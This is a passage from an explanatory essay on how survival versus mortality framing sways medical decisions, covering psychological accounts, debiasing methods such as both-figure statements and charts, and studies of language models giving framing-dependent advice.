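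Query theory therefore makes the distinctive prediction that getting people to consider their reasons in a different order should weaken the framing effect, even if the sentence stays the same. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by combining results from 27 papers. The frame affected the order of people's thoughts by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.41). When researchers manipulated the order, the effect of the frame on choice fell from d = 0.92 to d = 0.39.

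A drop of more than half is strong evidence that the order of thoughts matters, but weaker evidence that order causes more than half of the effect in ordinary life. Making people list certain reasons first may remove the frame's influence and also push their choice in a new direction. The order and content of people's thoughts also explained only part of the link between frame and choice. The papers covered gambles, choices between sooner and later rewards, and choices between options with several features, so the figures may not apply to a patient who hears one survival rate.

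Composto and colleagues treat query theory as compatible with prospect theory. They suggest that it may describe the mental process behind loss aversion, since there is no clear evidence that people react more emotionally to losses than to gains. Several of these explanations could be true of the same patient. The word "die" could bring an unpleasant thought to mind, which starts the search for reasons against surgery and leaves the patient with the gist that some people die.

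### "At least 90%"

The two sentences may not mean the same thing to the patient. Mandel (2014) argued that people naturally understand "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". On this reading, an operation that "90% survive" might have a survival rate of 95%, and one from which "10% die" might have a mortality rate of 15%. The patient would be comparing a survival rate of at least 90% with one of at most 90%, and it would make sense to prefer the first. If this is the whole explanation, the effect should disappear when the surgeon says "exactly 90%" and "exactly 10%".

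McKenzie and colleagues doubt that reading stated numbers as minimums explains much, because framing effects also occur in gambles for money, where people are unlikely to read a stated sum that way. The allergy experiments give another reason for doubt, since the frame still affected people's ratings even though "74 of 100" sounds like a count and not a lower limit.

The linguist Geurts (2011) objected more broadly that the two statements in the disease problem are not synonyms. The same goes for the surgeon's figures. "It's good that 90% survive" is a normal thing to say, whereas "it's good that 10% die" is appalling. McKenzie and colleagues replied that a difference in meaning justifies a different choice only if the patient can learn something useful about the operation from it.

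### What the speaker's choice reveals

Information leakage is one account of how a frame could convey more than the stated probability. Suppose 90% of patients survive an operation. If the usual survival rate for similar operations is 85%, the survivors stand out, and the surgeon is more likely to say "90% survive." If the usual rate is 95%, the deaths stand out, and the surgeon is more likely to say "10% die." The patient can therefore learn something about the usual rate from the surgeon's wording.

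McKenzie and Nelson (2003) tested how speakers choose a frame and what listeners infer from it. People describing a treatment were more likely to give its mortality rate when that rate was higher than the reference level. People told that a new treatment had "50% survival" were more likely than those told "50% mortality" to infer that the old treatment had a lower survival rate. Similarly, speakers tended to call a cup of water "half empty" if it had previously been full, and listeners who heard "half empty" tended to guess that it had been.

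*Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) added experiments that did not rely on imagined conversations. In one, people rolled a die with black and white sides six times and then described the result. Among those who rolled black three times, 83% described the result in terms of black if the die had one black side, compared with 36% if it had five. In another, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one and were then asked to put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on a marked square. Those asked for a half-empty cup more often chose the one that had started full. Participants' answers to follow-up questions showed that they had not guessed the purpose of the task.

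We can use the figures from the die experiment to estimate how much a patient could learn. Imagine 200 surgeons who each offer an operation with a 90% survival rate. For 100 of them, the usual rate for comparable treatments is 85%, and for the other 100 it is 95%. Suppose they choose their words in the same way as the people rolling dice:

| Surgeon's words | Usual rate is 85% | Usual rate is 95% | Share of operations better than usual |
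|---|---|---|---|
| "90% survive" | 83 | 36 | 83 of 119 (70%) |
| "10% die" | 17 | 64 | 17 of 81 (21%) |

Before the surgeon speaks, a patient who knows only these totals should think the operation is equally likely to be better or worse than usual. Afterwards, the patient's best estimate of the usual survival rate is 88% if the surgeon mentioned survival and 93% if the surgeon mentioned death, so the operation seems about two points better than usual in the first case and about three points worse in the second. In both cases the patient believes that 90 of 100 people survive and is reasoning correctly.

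A speaker's choice of frame can also reveal their opinion. Sher and McKenzie had people describe a research team with a fixed number of successes and failures. Those who had read that the team was excellent were more likely to mention its successes than those who had read that it was hopeless. A patient might therefore hear "90% survive" as a mild recommendation. This could matter even when there is no other treatment to compare and knowing the usual survival rate would be of little use.

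### Does leakage cause the effect?

In their basketball study, Leong and others also tested whether these inferences are enough to change people's judgments. One group read that a player had made 40% or missed 60% of his shots, and estimated the figure for a typical player. A second group read the player's complete record, both shots made and shots missed, along with an estimate from someone in the first group. They rated the player more highly when the estimate came from someone who had read "made". The second group never saw a one-sided description of the player, but showed the usual pattern because they had received the inference that such a description produces.

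If people respond to the frame only because of what it reveals about the speaker, the effect should disappear when the speaker has no choice of words. Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, tested this with 439 students. Some read that a fellow recruiter had decided how to describe the basketball player, and others read that a computer had picked the wording at random. The frame affected both groups, with no sign of a weaker effect when the computer had chosen. In two further experiments, a torn label on a packet of beef made one of the descriptions harder for a friend to use, but this didn't change the framing effect.

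In a fourth experiment, by contrast, listeners stopped relying on the frame when speakers gained from misleading them. Students played a game in pairs. The speaker saw two cups and described one of them as partly "full" or partly "empty", and the listener guessed whether it was fuller than the other cup, which was hidden from the listener. When both players scored for a correct guess, listeners guessed "fuller" 76% of the time after "full" and 33% after "empty". When speakers scored for wrong guesses, the figures were 51% and 50%.

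However, the game is less like ordinary conversation than it seems. When Leong reversed the question to ask whether the hidden cup was fuller, 49 new pairs were as likely to use the opposite code as the expected one (40% each). Some of the original pattern may have come from matching "full" with "fuller".

*From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports a similar contrast in six experiments with 1,211 people. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose a frame sometimes weakened the framing effect, but putting the speaker and listener in competition weakened it consistently. People seem better at discounting a frame when it comes from an opponent than when the speaker had no choice of wording.

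Supporters of the leakage account can explain this by saying that the inference may be so quick and automatic in ordinary conversation that conscious knowledge doesn't stop it. Sher and McKenzie compare it to reading a face: Bob may know that a nervous disorder curls the corners of Sue's mouth, but Sue still looks happy to him. But we would also expect the random-computer result if "made" simply sounds better than "missed", so the experiment doesn't show whether people are making an automatic inference or responding to an association.

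Leakage explains responses to a single figure better than it explains choices between two treatments with known rates. Respondents in the mail survey saw figures for both drugs, so they did not need to infer the usual rate from the wording, but the frame still affected their preferences.

It is also unclear whether leakage explains the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie gave people complete descriptions of the programs and asked them to describe the options to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But most people described the gamble in the same mixed way whichever option they preferred. The original problem, however, uses one frame for both options. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown why a joint "saved" frame should give a listener a reason to choose the sure program.

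### Are framing effects irrational?

Tversky and Kahneman took framing effects as proof that no theory could both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should. Their argument depends on description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same decision. Under this principle, a patient who accepts surgery in one frame and refuses it in the other has made an error.

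Leakage weakens this argument by changing what counts as equivalent. Sher and McKenzie call two frames information equivalent if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. They argue that invariance should apply only to such frames. In the example with 200 surgeons, "90% survive" and "10% die" are not information equivalent, and a patient who ignored the difference would be ignoring evidence. *On glasses half full or half empty*, a philosophical article, likewise supports revising the principle so that descriptions count as equivalent only if they preserve any implicit information that matters to the decision.

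McKenzie and colleagues also question the assumption that a rational person always has complete preferences, either preferring one option or being exactly indifferent. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having a precise price in mind. Similarly, a patient might rate life with lasting pain after surgery somewhere between 0.8 and 1 and be unable to be more exact. The operation is then worth between 0.72 and 0.90, while the drug is worth 0.85. The operation is better only if the patient's rating is above about 0.94, and the patient has no settled view on whether it is. Choosing surgery in one frame and the drug in the other therefore does not go against any preference this patient has.

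This is a good defence of the patient, but it applies only when the options are close. If the drug had a survival rate of 60%, the operation would be better at every rating in the range, and a frame that led the patient to choose the drug would have caused an error. The defence also doesn't justify letting the frame determine the choice. It shows that the patient has not been inconsistent, but the frame may still have undermined the patient's autonomy.

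Inconsistent choices can also combine to leave people worse off. McKenzie and colleagues mention an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky (1984) in which people made one choice about gains and another about losses. Together, the two choices people tended to make produced a slightly worse gamble than the opposite two would have. Incomplete preferences cannot justify that result, since everyone prefers more money to less.

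Kahneman believed that people who show framing effects wish they could avoid them. The evidence for this is mixed. Frisch (1993) asked people who had answered the disease problem inconsistently whether the two versions should be treated alike, and 69% said yes in one experiment but 47% in another. McKenzie and colleagues asked whether a patient should be influenced by a doctor's choice between "80% cured" and "20% remain sick". Just over half of participants thought being influenced would be in the patient's interest, even though they had seen a pie chart of the results. Arguments for and against description invariance made no significant difference to their answers.

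In another of their experiments, people rated ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% gave it two different ratings. After seeing the descriptions side by side, only 15% of participants changed any of their answers. Those who had shown a framing effect rated such differences as slightly reasonable on average, and the others rated them as unreasonable. This is a problem for Kahneman's view, but it doesn't settle whether the responses were rational, because people often defend an answer they have just given.

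The evidence suggests that whether it is irrational to be swayed by the frame depends on the circumstances. A patient who hears one figure from a surgeon has some reason to take the wording into account, because speakers choose their words systematically. When a computer picks the frame at random, or when both survival rates are already on the page, that reason is missing or much weaker, yet the effect often remains. A patient who has a definite preference and changes it because of the frame in those cases violates description invariance, even under Sher and McKenzie's stricter definition of equivalence.

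McKenzie and colleagues add that failing in an artificial experiment does not mean that people make mistakes in everyday life. They borrow this distinction from the psychologist Funder, who illustrated it with visual illusions. A drawing of two tables can fool us about their sizes because we use depth cues that work well with real tables. Responding to a randomly chosen frame could similarly be a side effect of a habit that is useful only as long as most speakers choose their words for a reason.

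### When the speaker is a machine

When an AI system tells a patient "90% survive", its choice of words may not depend on whether that survival rate is higher than usual. Suppose it mentions survival in 60% of its answers, whatever the usual rate. If it answered the patients of all 200 surgeons, 120 would read the survival figure, 60 from each group, so the chance that their operation was better than usual would still be 50%. A patient who read the answer as if a surgeon had written it would put that chance at 70%, and would be misled even though the figure was true and perfectly calibrated.

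Leong's experiment suggests that telling patients an answer's wording is random might not help, since students responded to the frame even after reading that a computer had picked it. People do seem to discount frames chosen by an opponent, but a patient who asks an AI system for help has no obvious reason to see it as an opponent.

The machine's wording could also depend on how the patient asks. If a patient asks "how likely am I to die?" and the system answers "10% die" only to match the question, the patient could mistake wording prompted by their own fear for a sign that the operation is unusually dangerous.

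## Can a speaker avoid picking a frame?

A surgeon who doesn't want the wording to influence the patient could give both the survival and mortality rates, draw a chart, look for words that suggest neither life nor death, or help the patient judge the risk without being swayed by the wording. Some philosophers argue that no description can be neutral, but a method that doesn't eliminate the framing effect might still make it much smaller.

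### Giving both figures

The simplest way to avoid picking a frame is to give both figures, as in "90 of 100 patients survive this operation and 10 die." In experiments on cancer treatment, however, people who heard both figures usually chose more like those who heard only the survival figure than like those who heard only the mortality figure.

O'Connor, Boyd and colleagues (1985), in *Eliciting Preferences for Alternative Cancer Drug Treatments*, questioned 208 visitors to a cancer institute in Ontario and 216 nursing students. Participants read the probability of surviving, the probability of dying, or both. The framing effect depended mainly on whether the description contained the word "survive", which a both-frames statement does. (The effect also went in the opposite direction to the one the researchers had predicted.)

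O'Connor found a similar pattern in 1989, according to *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a review of 28 studies. People compared a toxic but more effective treatment with a milder, less effective one. Those who read only about deaths found the toxic treatment less desirable than did those who read about survival or about both. The reviewers rated the experiment's quality as low.

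The clearest figures come from *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, in which 404 medical students considered surgery and radiation for cancer. Only 50 of 100 patients survived this operation, but more of them were alive after five years than with radiation. Some students chose for themselves and others advised a patient, on a scale from 1 (confident in radiation) to 6 (confident in surgery). These were the average answers:

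| Task | Survival frame | Both figures | Mortality frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing for oneself | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |
| Advising a patient | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |

When students giving advice saw both figures, their average response was about 70% of the way from the mortality-frame average to the survival-frame average. Misreading is an unlikely explanation, because the mortality text gave the new deaths at each date rather than the running totals that confused students in Milan. The frame had no significant effect on students who chose for themselves. If practising doctors respond the same way, they may need to see both figures before advising a patient.

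These results suggest that a surgeon who adds "10% die" to "90% survive" would change few decisions, while one who adds "90% survive" to "10% die" could change many. One possible reason is that "survive" is so reassuring that it outweighs "die". Another is that the mortality figure alone misleads people and the survival figure corrects this.

*Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding* (Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues, 2002) provides some support for the second explanation. The researchers gave graphs about preventive surgery to 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia. A survival curve starts at 100% and falls as patients die, while a mortality curve starts at zero and rises. People who saw only mortality curves answered questions about the graphs less accurately than people who saw survival curves or both. They were also less likely to want the surgery, perhaps because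 some had misread its benefit.

Giving more figures can also help people judge a treatment. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) reports that in the mail survey about an old drug and a new one, doctors and patients were most accurate when they saw survival, mortality and the relative reduction in mortality together.

More figures can also confuse people, however. *Method of Presenting Risk* describes an experiment in which 203 medical students saw the benefit of chemotherapy first in one of four formats and then in all four. The first format affected their decisions, but the differences between groups disappeared once everybody had seen all four. This suggests that a patient who has heard a one-sided figure can still benefit from hearing the rest. But the students also said they were more confused, and four formats are much more to take in than "90 survive and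 10 die".

Some patients may not want the second figure. In a small interview study by Davey and colleagues (2003), which the cancer review summarises, 25 of 26 participants preferred positive wording and one preferred a mixture.

### Does it matter which figure comes first?

A speaker who gives both figures has to say one of them first. Director (2024) argues in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* that giving both therefore replaces the framing effect with an order effect. Chwang (2015) considers the same problem in *Consent's Been Framed* and credits it to other philosophers, including Hanna. A patient who fixates on the first description might accept an operation with "90% survival, 10% mortality" but refuse one with "10% mortality, 90% survival".

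Two studies by the same pair of psychologists produced different results on how much the order matters when people are given both figures. Gamliel and Kreiner (2013), in *Is a picture worth a thousand words?*, asked 155 people at an Israeli train station whether they would recommend a driving instructor. Some read that 85% of the instructor's students passed their test the first time, some read that 15% failed, and the rest read both figures in one order or the other. Kreiner and Gamliel (2015), in *Looking at Both Sides of the Coin*, gave 400 online participants similar descriptions of ground beef and a basketball player, either in writing or as a recording.

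The table shows, in standard deviations (d), how much more favourable people's answers were in the positive version than in the negative one. When people received both figures, the positive version was the one that gave the positive figure first.

| Experiment | One figure | Both figures |
|---|---|---|
| Driving instructor, written (2013) | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Beef and basketball, written (2015) | 0.93 | 0.16 |
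| Beef and basketball, spoken (2015) | 1.18 | 0.09 |

In the first experiment, changing the order of the figures had almost as much effect as leaving one out. In the second, order had hardly any effect, even when people listened to a recording and couldn't reread the first figure. The second result deserves more weight because the study was larger. With only about 38 people in each group, the 0.52 in the first row is compatible with a true effect anywhere from almost zero to about 1.

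The average effect across the three rows, weighted by the number of people in each comparison, is 0.92 with one figure and 0.24 with both. If half of patients would accept an operation after the less favourable wording, an effect of 0.92 means that about 82% would accept it after the other wording, a net difference of 32 patients in 100. An effect of 0.24 means that about 59% would, a net difference of 9. This is only a rough guide, because nobody in these experiments was judging an operation.

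Bigman and colleagues (2010), whose study Gamliel and Kreiner summarise, also found little sign of an order effect. They described a vaccine as effective against the virus strains that cause 70% of cervical cancers, as ineffective against those that cause 30%, or in both ways. When people read only one figure, the frame significantly changed how effective they thought the vaccine was, but when they read both, the order made no significant difference. Director is right that an order effect can occur, but on this evidence it is about a quarter the size of the framing effect it replaces.

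### Charts and icon arrays

A chart can show the living and the dead at the same time, so it doesn't have to put either first. For example, the surgeon could use an icon array, a grid of 100 small figures, and colour 90 as survivors and 10 as deaths.

*How to Reduce the Effect of Framing on Messages About Health* (Garcia-Retamero and Galesic, 2010) tested charts with nationally representative samples of 492 Americans and 495 Germans. Participants judged the risk of an operation after reading either the chance of surviving it or the chance of dying from it. Pie charts and bar charts removed almost all of the framing effect, while icon arrays reduced it less. This is good evidence for the surgeon's case because it concerns surgical risk and the samples weren't limited to students. But the study measured how risky people thought the operation was, not whether they would have it.

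The same study found that people with low numeracy were more susceptible to framing than people with high numeracy, whereas the comparisons of doctors with patients had found no such difference. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* also reports this result. Charts also reduced the framing effect more for people with low numeracy, so they are most useful to the patients who are most likely to be influenced by a single figure.

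*Reducing the effect of framed messages about health* (Garcia-Retamero, Cokely and Galesic, 2012) found that visual displays could also counter the effect of framing in messages to young adults about sexually transmitted diseases.

A chart can be one-sided too. Garcia-Retamero and Galesic showed everyone the same chart, regardless of which sentence each person had read. Gamliel and Kreiner instead used pie charts that showed either the driving instructor's passes or the failures in bright red, with only a faint outline for the rest of the circle. The framing effect was 0.94 with these charts and 1.08 with words alone, so the charts made hardly any difference.

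In a further experiment with 149 people, the text mentioned both passing and failing, and a pie chart showed the proportions. The effect was 0.36 when the chart highlighted one outcome and −0.25, slightly in the opposite direction, when it showed both in equally strong colours. Neither figure was statistically significant. Gamliel and Kreiner conclude that the balanced chart eliminated the effect, but with fewer than 40 people in each group, an effect of up to about 0.2 in the usual direction could remain. The text contained no percentages, so the experiment did not test a balanced chart alongside "90% survive and 10% die".

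Adding deaths to a survival chart can balance the presentation, but it can also change people's choices. The cancer review describes a 2010 experiment in which people compared hormonal therapy alone with hormonal therapy plus chemotherapy. Some saw icon arrays of survivors only, and others saw arrays that also showed deaths and their causes. Those who saw only survivors were less likely to want the added chemotherapy, reported the total chance of survival more accurately, and liked their charts better. The added information therefore made the survival figures harder to read. A chart that shows only survivors and deaths should be easier to read than one that also separates the causes of death.

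### Words that favour neither outcome

A surgeon who avoids the words "survive" and "die" still picks a frame by saying what the percentage refers to. "A 90% success rate" is a survival frame in different words, and "a 10% risk" is a mortality frame because people normally use "risk" for something they want to avoid. "Outcome" sounds neutral only until the surgeon says which outcome has the 90% chance. O'Connor's results do suggest a reason to try avoiding "survive", since its presence was the main source of the framing effect.

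Vaguer words would also make the statement less clear. A patient could take "a 10% risk" to mean a risk of complications rather than death. Other pairs of words have framing effects too. The choice between "pass" and "fail" changed people's opinions of a driving instructor, and the choice between "lean" and "fat" changed their opinions of beef.

The question that follows the figures may also matter. Gamliel, Barokas and Kreiner report in *The Role of Attention in Framing* that the positive or negative wording of a question can weaken the framing effect. This fits their view that people neglect the unstated outcome, since a question may remind them of it.

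### Thinking it through

The surgeon could also keep the description the same and change how the patient uses it. Almashat and colleagues (2008), who had repeated the lung cancer experiment, used a short questionnaire that asked participants to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment and the information that mattered most to their choice. Chwang reports that this eliminated the framing effect. The study was small, so it may have missed a weaker effect. The result still fits query theory, because listing the reasons on both sides should make it matter less which ones come to mind first.

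Having enough time also seems to reduce the framing effect. In *The Effect of Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off on Attribute-Framing Bias*, Kreiner and Gamliel found a larger effect when they encouraged people to answer quickly than when they encouraged accuracy. A patient who has days to decide therefore has an advantage over one who must sign a form within minutes.

Careful attention to the numbers doesn't by itself prevent framing effects, however. In a 2011 study by Woodhead and colleagues, which the cancer review includes, the frame affected people who chose between surgery and radiation based on the figures in the scenario rather than personal experience. Someone who reasons carefully from "10% die" still starts with only one of the two figures.

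The evidence that warnings help is weaker. Chwang suggests telling patients that the two figures are equivalent and that people tend to respond to the wording. He cites a study in which a brief instruction to "think like a scientist" reduced framing effects. Director is doubtful and quotes the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who finds little evidence that teaching people about their biases removes them. In the beef experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, most participants kept their answers after seeing the two labels side by side. The experiment didn't test a warning, but its result suggests that pointing out the equivalence may often leave a patient's choice unchanged.

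### Is there a neutral frame?

Hanna (2011) argued that there may be no neutral way to state a risk. Chwang develops two arguments that support this, one against presenting the risk in every frame and the other against looking for a neutral frame.

A speaker who gives both figures can still mislead a patient, whichever figure comes first. Imagine a patient who is pessimistic by nature but becomes too optimistic, by their own standards, whenever they hear the word "survival". The cancer experiments support this concern, since choices made after hearing both figures were closer to those made in the survival frame. "90% survive and 10% die" and "10% die and 90% survive" could therefore lead to the same choices and still both favour surgery.

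Chwang's second argument is that a chart is another frame. Suppose one pie chart shows survival in blue and death in red, and another reverses the colours. A patient who notices red more easily might accept the operation after seeing one chart and refuse it after seeing the other, and we couldn't say which chart was neutral. Gamliel and Kreiner describe a real example, an experiment by Sun and colleagues (2012) in which people looked at a graph of two MP3 players, one more reliable and the other more capable. They rated whichever player was better on the quality with the longer axis higher than the other.

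Even a chart that everyone agreed to call neutral might not reveal what each patient wants. Chwang imagines two patients who would refuse surgery after hearing "10% mortality" but accept it after seeing a pie chart. Perhaps only one of them really wants the operation. Some people identify with their fear of loss and others with their hope of gain, so no single description can suit both.

Chwang therefore proposes aiming instead for the patient to make the same choice whichever frame the speaker uses. The speaker then doesn't need to defend any description as neutral. Chwang considers the objection that the method of debiasing could itself affect the choice. For example, patients who think like scientists might all accept the operation, and patients who think like insurance agents might all refuse it. Chwang replies that there is no evidence of this yet, and that further debiasing could deal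 with it. Director argues against debiasing in general, on the grounds that so many small details influence a choice that nobody can remove them all.

Given these arguments, the surgeon can't find a description that is certain to be neutral. How much the remaining influence matters depends on how many patients would choose differently under another wording. By the rough estimate above, giving both figures reduces that number from 32 in 100 to 9. Flusberg and colleagues similarly call framing unavoidable but its effects avoidable, because people can restate an issue for themselves.

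The best-supported method is to give both the survival and mortality figures, with a simple bar or pie chart that makes the two outcomes equally prominent. Patients with low numeracy are likely to benefit most from the chart. Asking patients to list the reasons for and against surgery is also promising, though it needs larger trials. The remaining framing effect may be smaller in hospitals than in these experiments. *Describing treatment effects to patients* found weaker evidence of framing in studies that had better methods or examined actual decisions. The surgeon still has to say one number first, and hearing "90" before "10" might sway a patient who is almost evenly divided, but it is unlikely to change the mind of one with a clear preference.

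## How do language models react to framed probabilities, and how do they frame their own?

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A patient who asks one for advice may repeat a surgeon's figure, such as "10% of patients die", and the advice could depend on whether the figure is given as deaths or survival. The model also frames risks itself when it describes them in its answer.

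### An early test with lung cancer

In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) used short clinical cases to test two models for ten biases found in people. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes their framing test, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 answered as 500 imaginary clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, gender and place of work. For a lung cancer case, 75% of the answers recommended surgery when the case gave survival statistics, compared with 12% when it gave mortality statistics.

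The 63-point difference was almost twice the 34 points that earlier studies found among human physicians. Poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain it, because GPT-4 was right more than 90% of the time in another case where it had to calculate the probability of a disease from a screening test. Statistical training doesn't seem to protect people from framing either.

All 500 clinicians were GPT-4, however, and their invented backgrounds made no significant difference to the results. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about GPT-4 but little about other models. Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no framing effect in the same lung cancer case. Both models are now several generations old.

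### The same odds, different advice

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a task more like the patient's. GPT-5 drafted scenarios in which someone asks for advice about an important decision, and the researchers selected and edited 240 of them. A quarter were about health care, and the rest were about finance, education and careers, or legal and consumer rights. Each scenario came in versions with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of a good outcome.

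The researchers worded each probability in three ways. For a treatment with a 60% chance of a good outcome, these were:

- **Positive frame:** "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive health outcome"
- **Negative frame:** "a 40% chance that it will not lead to a positive health outcome"
- **"Neutral" wording:** "The estimated probability of a positive outcome is 60%"

The third version is also a positive frame, because it mentions only the good outcome. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and give less weight to comparisons with it. Without a neutral baseline, we can't tell whether the positive frame made the models too encouraging or the negative frame made them too cautious.

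Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to each question and rated the risk from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each model's responses to the positive and negative versions of the same scenario at the same odds. The answer differed in 32.4% of the 6,644 comparisons, but it changed between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%.

| Model | Recommendation changed | Changed between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
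| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, raises the average considerably. The other six changed their recommendations in about 27% of comparisons.

Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain". In 1,301 comparisons, a model answered "uncertain" in the positive frame and "no" in the negative frame. In another 681, it answered "yes" in the positive frame and "uncertain" in the negative frame. These two patterns make up 92% of the changes, and in both the negative frame led to less favourable advice. A test that counted only reversals between "yes" and "no" would have missed both patterns. An undecided patient could easily act on the difference between "it depends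 on what matters to you" and "don't have it".

The negative frame also raised the models' risk ratings by an average of 0.29 points. The increase was 0.54 points when the chance of a good outcome was 20%, but only 0.11 when it was 80%. If the trend continued, the frame would have little effect on the rating of an operation that 90% of patients survive. But the scenarios described failure only as the absence of a good outcome. Death is much worse, so a mortality frame such as "10% die" could have a larger effect.

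Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so some of these changes could have been random. To check, the researchers rewrote 32 scenarios in a more conversational style and asked three of the models each question three times. Answers differed in 7.1% of comparisons between identical questions and 34.3% of comparisons between opposite frames, so the frame had an effect well beyond random variation.

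The ranking of the models is less certain, because two of them switched order in the conversational test. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 14.1% of comparisons, less than half its rate in the main test, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 22.8% to 32.0%. A patient's exact phrasing may matter as much as which of these two models they use.

These changes are not necessarily mistakes, because most of the scenarios leave out what the person values and so have no single right answer. The frame might also reveal something about the person asking, just as a surgeon's wording can reveal something about an operation. Someone who writes "there's a 40% chance it won't work" may already have doubts, and a friend might reasonably notice them. But if those doubts change the model's answer from "uncertain" to "no", the person may mistake it for an independent opinion when it partly reflects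 their own worry.

### Does it help to state both probabilities?

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on the 32 conversational scenarios. The first was an instruction to identify the probabilities of both outcomes and base the recommendation on them, regardless of the question's wording. The second replaced the original probability with a statement that gave both frames, a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome.

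| Version of the question | Recommendation changed | Average rise in risk rating in the negative frame |
|---|---|---|
| One probability | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| One probability, with the instruction | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Both probabilities | 6.7% | −0.01 |

The both-frames statement did much better, but the test's design almost guaranteed this. Once the researchers replaced the probability, the positive and negative versions of a question were identical, so only random variation could make the answers differ. The 6.7% is about the same as the 7.1% found for repeated questions.

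So the statement removes the inconsistency, but not necessarily the influence of wording. In the cancer experiments, people who heard both figures tended to choose like those who heard only the survival figure. A model could lean the same way, and comparing its answers to two identical questions would not reveal it. The both-frames statement also always put the good outcome first. A better test would reverse the order for half the questions and compare the answers with the answers to each single-frame version.

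The method is still useful in practice. If one patient types "90% survive" and another types "10% die", software could turn both into the same statement before the model gives advice. If the rest of their questions matched, they would then get the same advice, apart from random variation. With figures for several dates, the software would have to distinguish running totals from new deaths.

We learn more about the models themselves from the instruction to look past the wording, because the questions they answered still differed. The instruction prevented only about a third of the changes, and the remaining rate of change, 22.8%, was still more than three times the rate of random variation.

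Having a model work through the opposite wording may help more. In *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026), a model answers a question, considers a version with the opposite framing, writes guidelines for a fair answer and then revises its first one. This resembles asking patients to list the reasons for and against surgery. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, the method reduced the difference between framings by an average of 92% across eight models. But the questions did not involve probabilities, and the models were small, so the method still needs testing on medical risks.

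### Leading questions from patients

Patients often ask a chatbot about a treatment without giving any figures. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested whether the wording of such a question changes what a model concludes from medical research. They gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked pairs of questions about the same summaries, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each answer reported a higher outcome with the treatment, a lower outcome, no difference or an uncertain effect.

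The conclusions agreed in 72.0% of the pairs with opposite wording and in 76.2% of the pairs where a model answered the same positive question twice. Most of the disagreement was therefore random, and the opposite wording added about four percentage points. Replacing the technical terms with plain language made no significant difference.

The difference grew in longer conversations. The simulated patient asked about the treatment, mentioned a friend's good or bad experience, asked for confirmation that the treatment was safe or dangerous, and then thanked the model for its advice. Agreement across these conversations was 70.7% with opposite wording and 78.4% without.

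The experiment is better understood as a test of leading questions, because its paired questions, unlike "90% survive" and "10% die", weren't equivalent descriptions. A friend's good or bad experience is weak evidence for or against a treatment. But it cannot change what the trials found, so the models' conclusions about the trials should have stayed the same.

Opposite wording had a much smaller effect here than in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where it added about 27 points to the random variation. This may be because Yun and colleagues measured what the models said about the evidence, while Zhang and colleagues asked what the person should do. Advice requires weighing a good outcome against a bad one, so wording can affect it more. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments also used different models and measures. If it is right, a patient can rely more on a model's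 account of the evidence than on its recommendation.

### Sure options and gambles

Other researchers have tested models on risky-choice framing. These experiments say less about how a model responds to a single survival figure.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, compared reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, with conversational models, which answer directly. Of the 20 models tested in 2026, only the conversational ones were sensitive to the frame.

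However, their example of a framing effect changes the outcomes, not just the wording. An 80% chance of gaining 5 becomes an 80% chance of losing 5, and a sure gain of 3.5 becomes a sure loss of 3.5. Someone who cares only about the average result should take the first gamble, which is worth 4, but choose the sure loss over the second, which is worth −4. If the main experiment used the same kind of pair, it tested how models treat gains and losses, and description invariance doesn't require them to treat the two alike.

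The result also doesn't seem to hold for advice about a single option. The reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each changed their recommendations in about a third of the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used four scenarios closer to the 600-person disease problem, involving an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, the safe option saved a third of what was at risk, while the gamble saved everything or nothing. The researchers wrote every scenario in both frames and had the models answer without reasoning first.

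They also tested whether further information reduced the framing effect. In some runs, a model could choose up to two, three or four of seven cards with details such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option without cards, and how many percentage points lower that share was in the negative frame.

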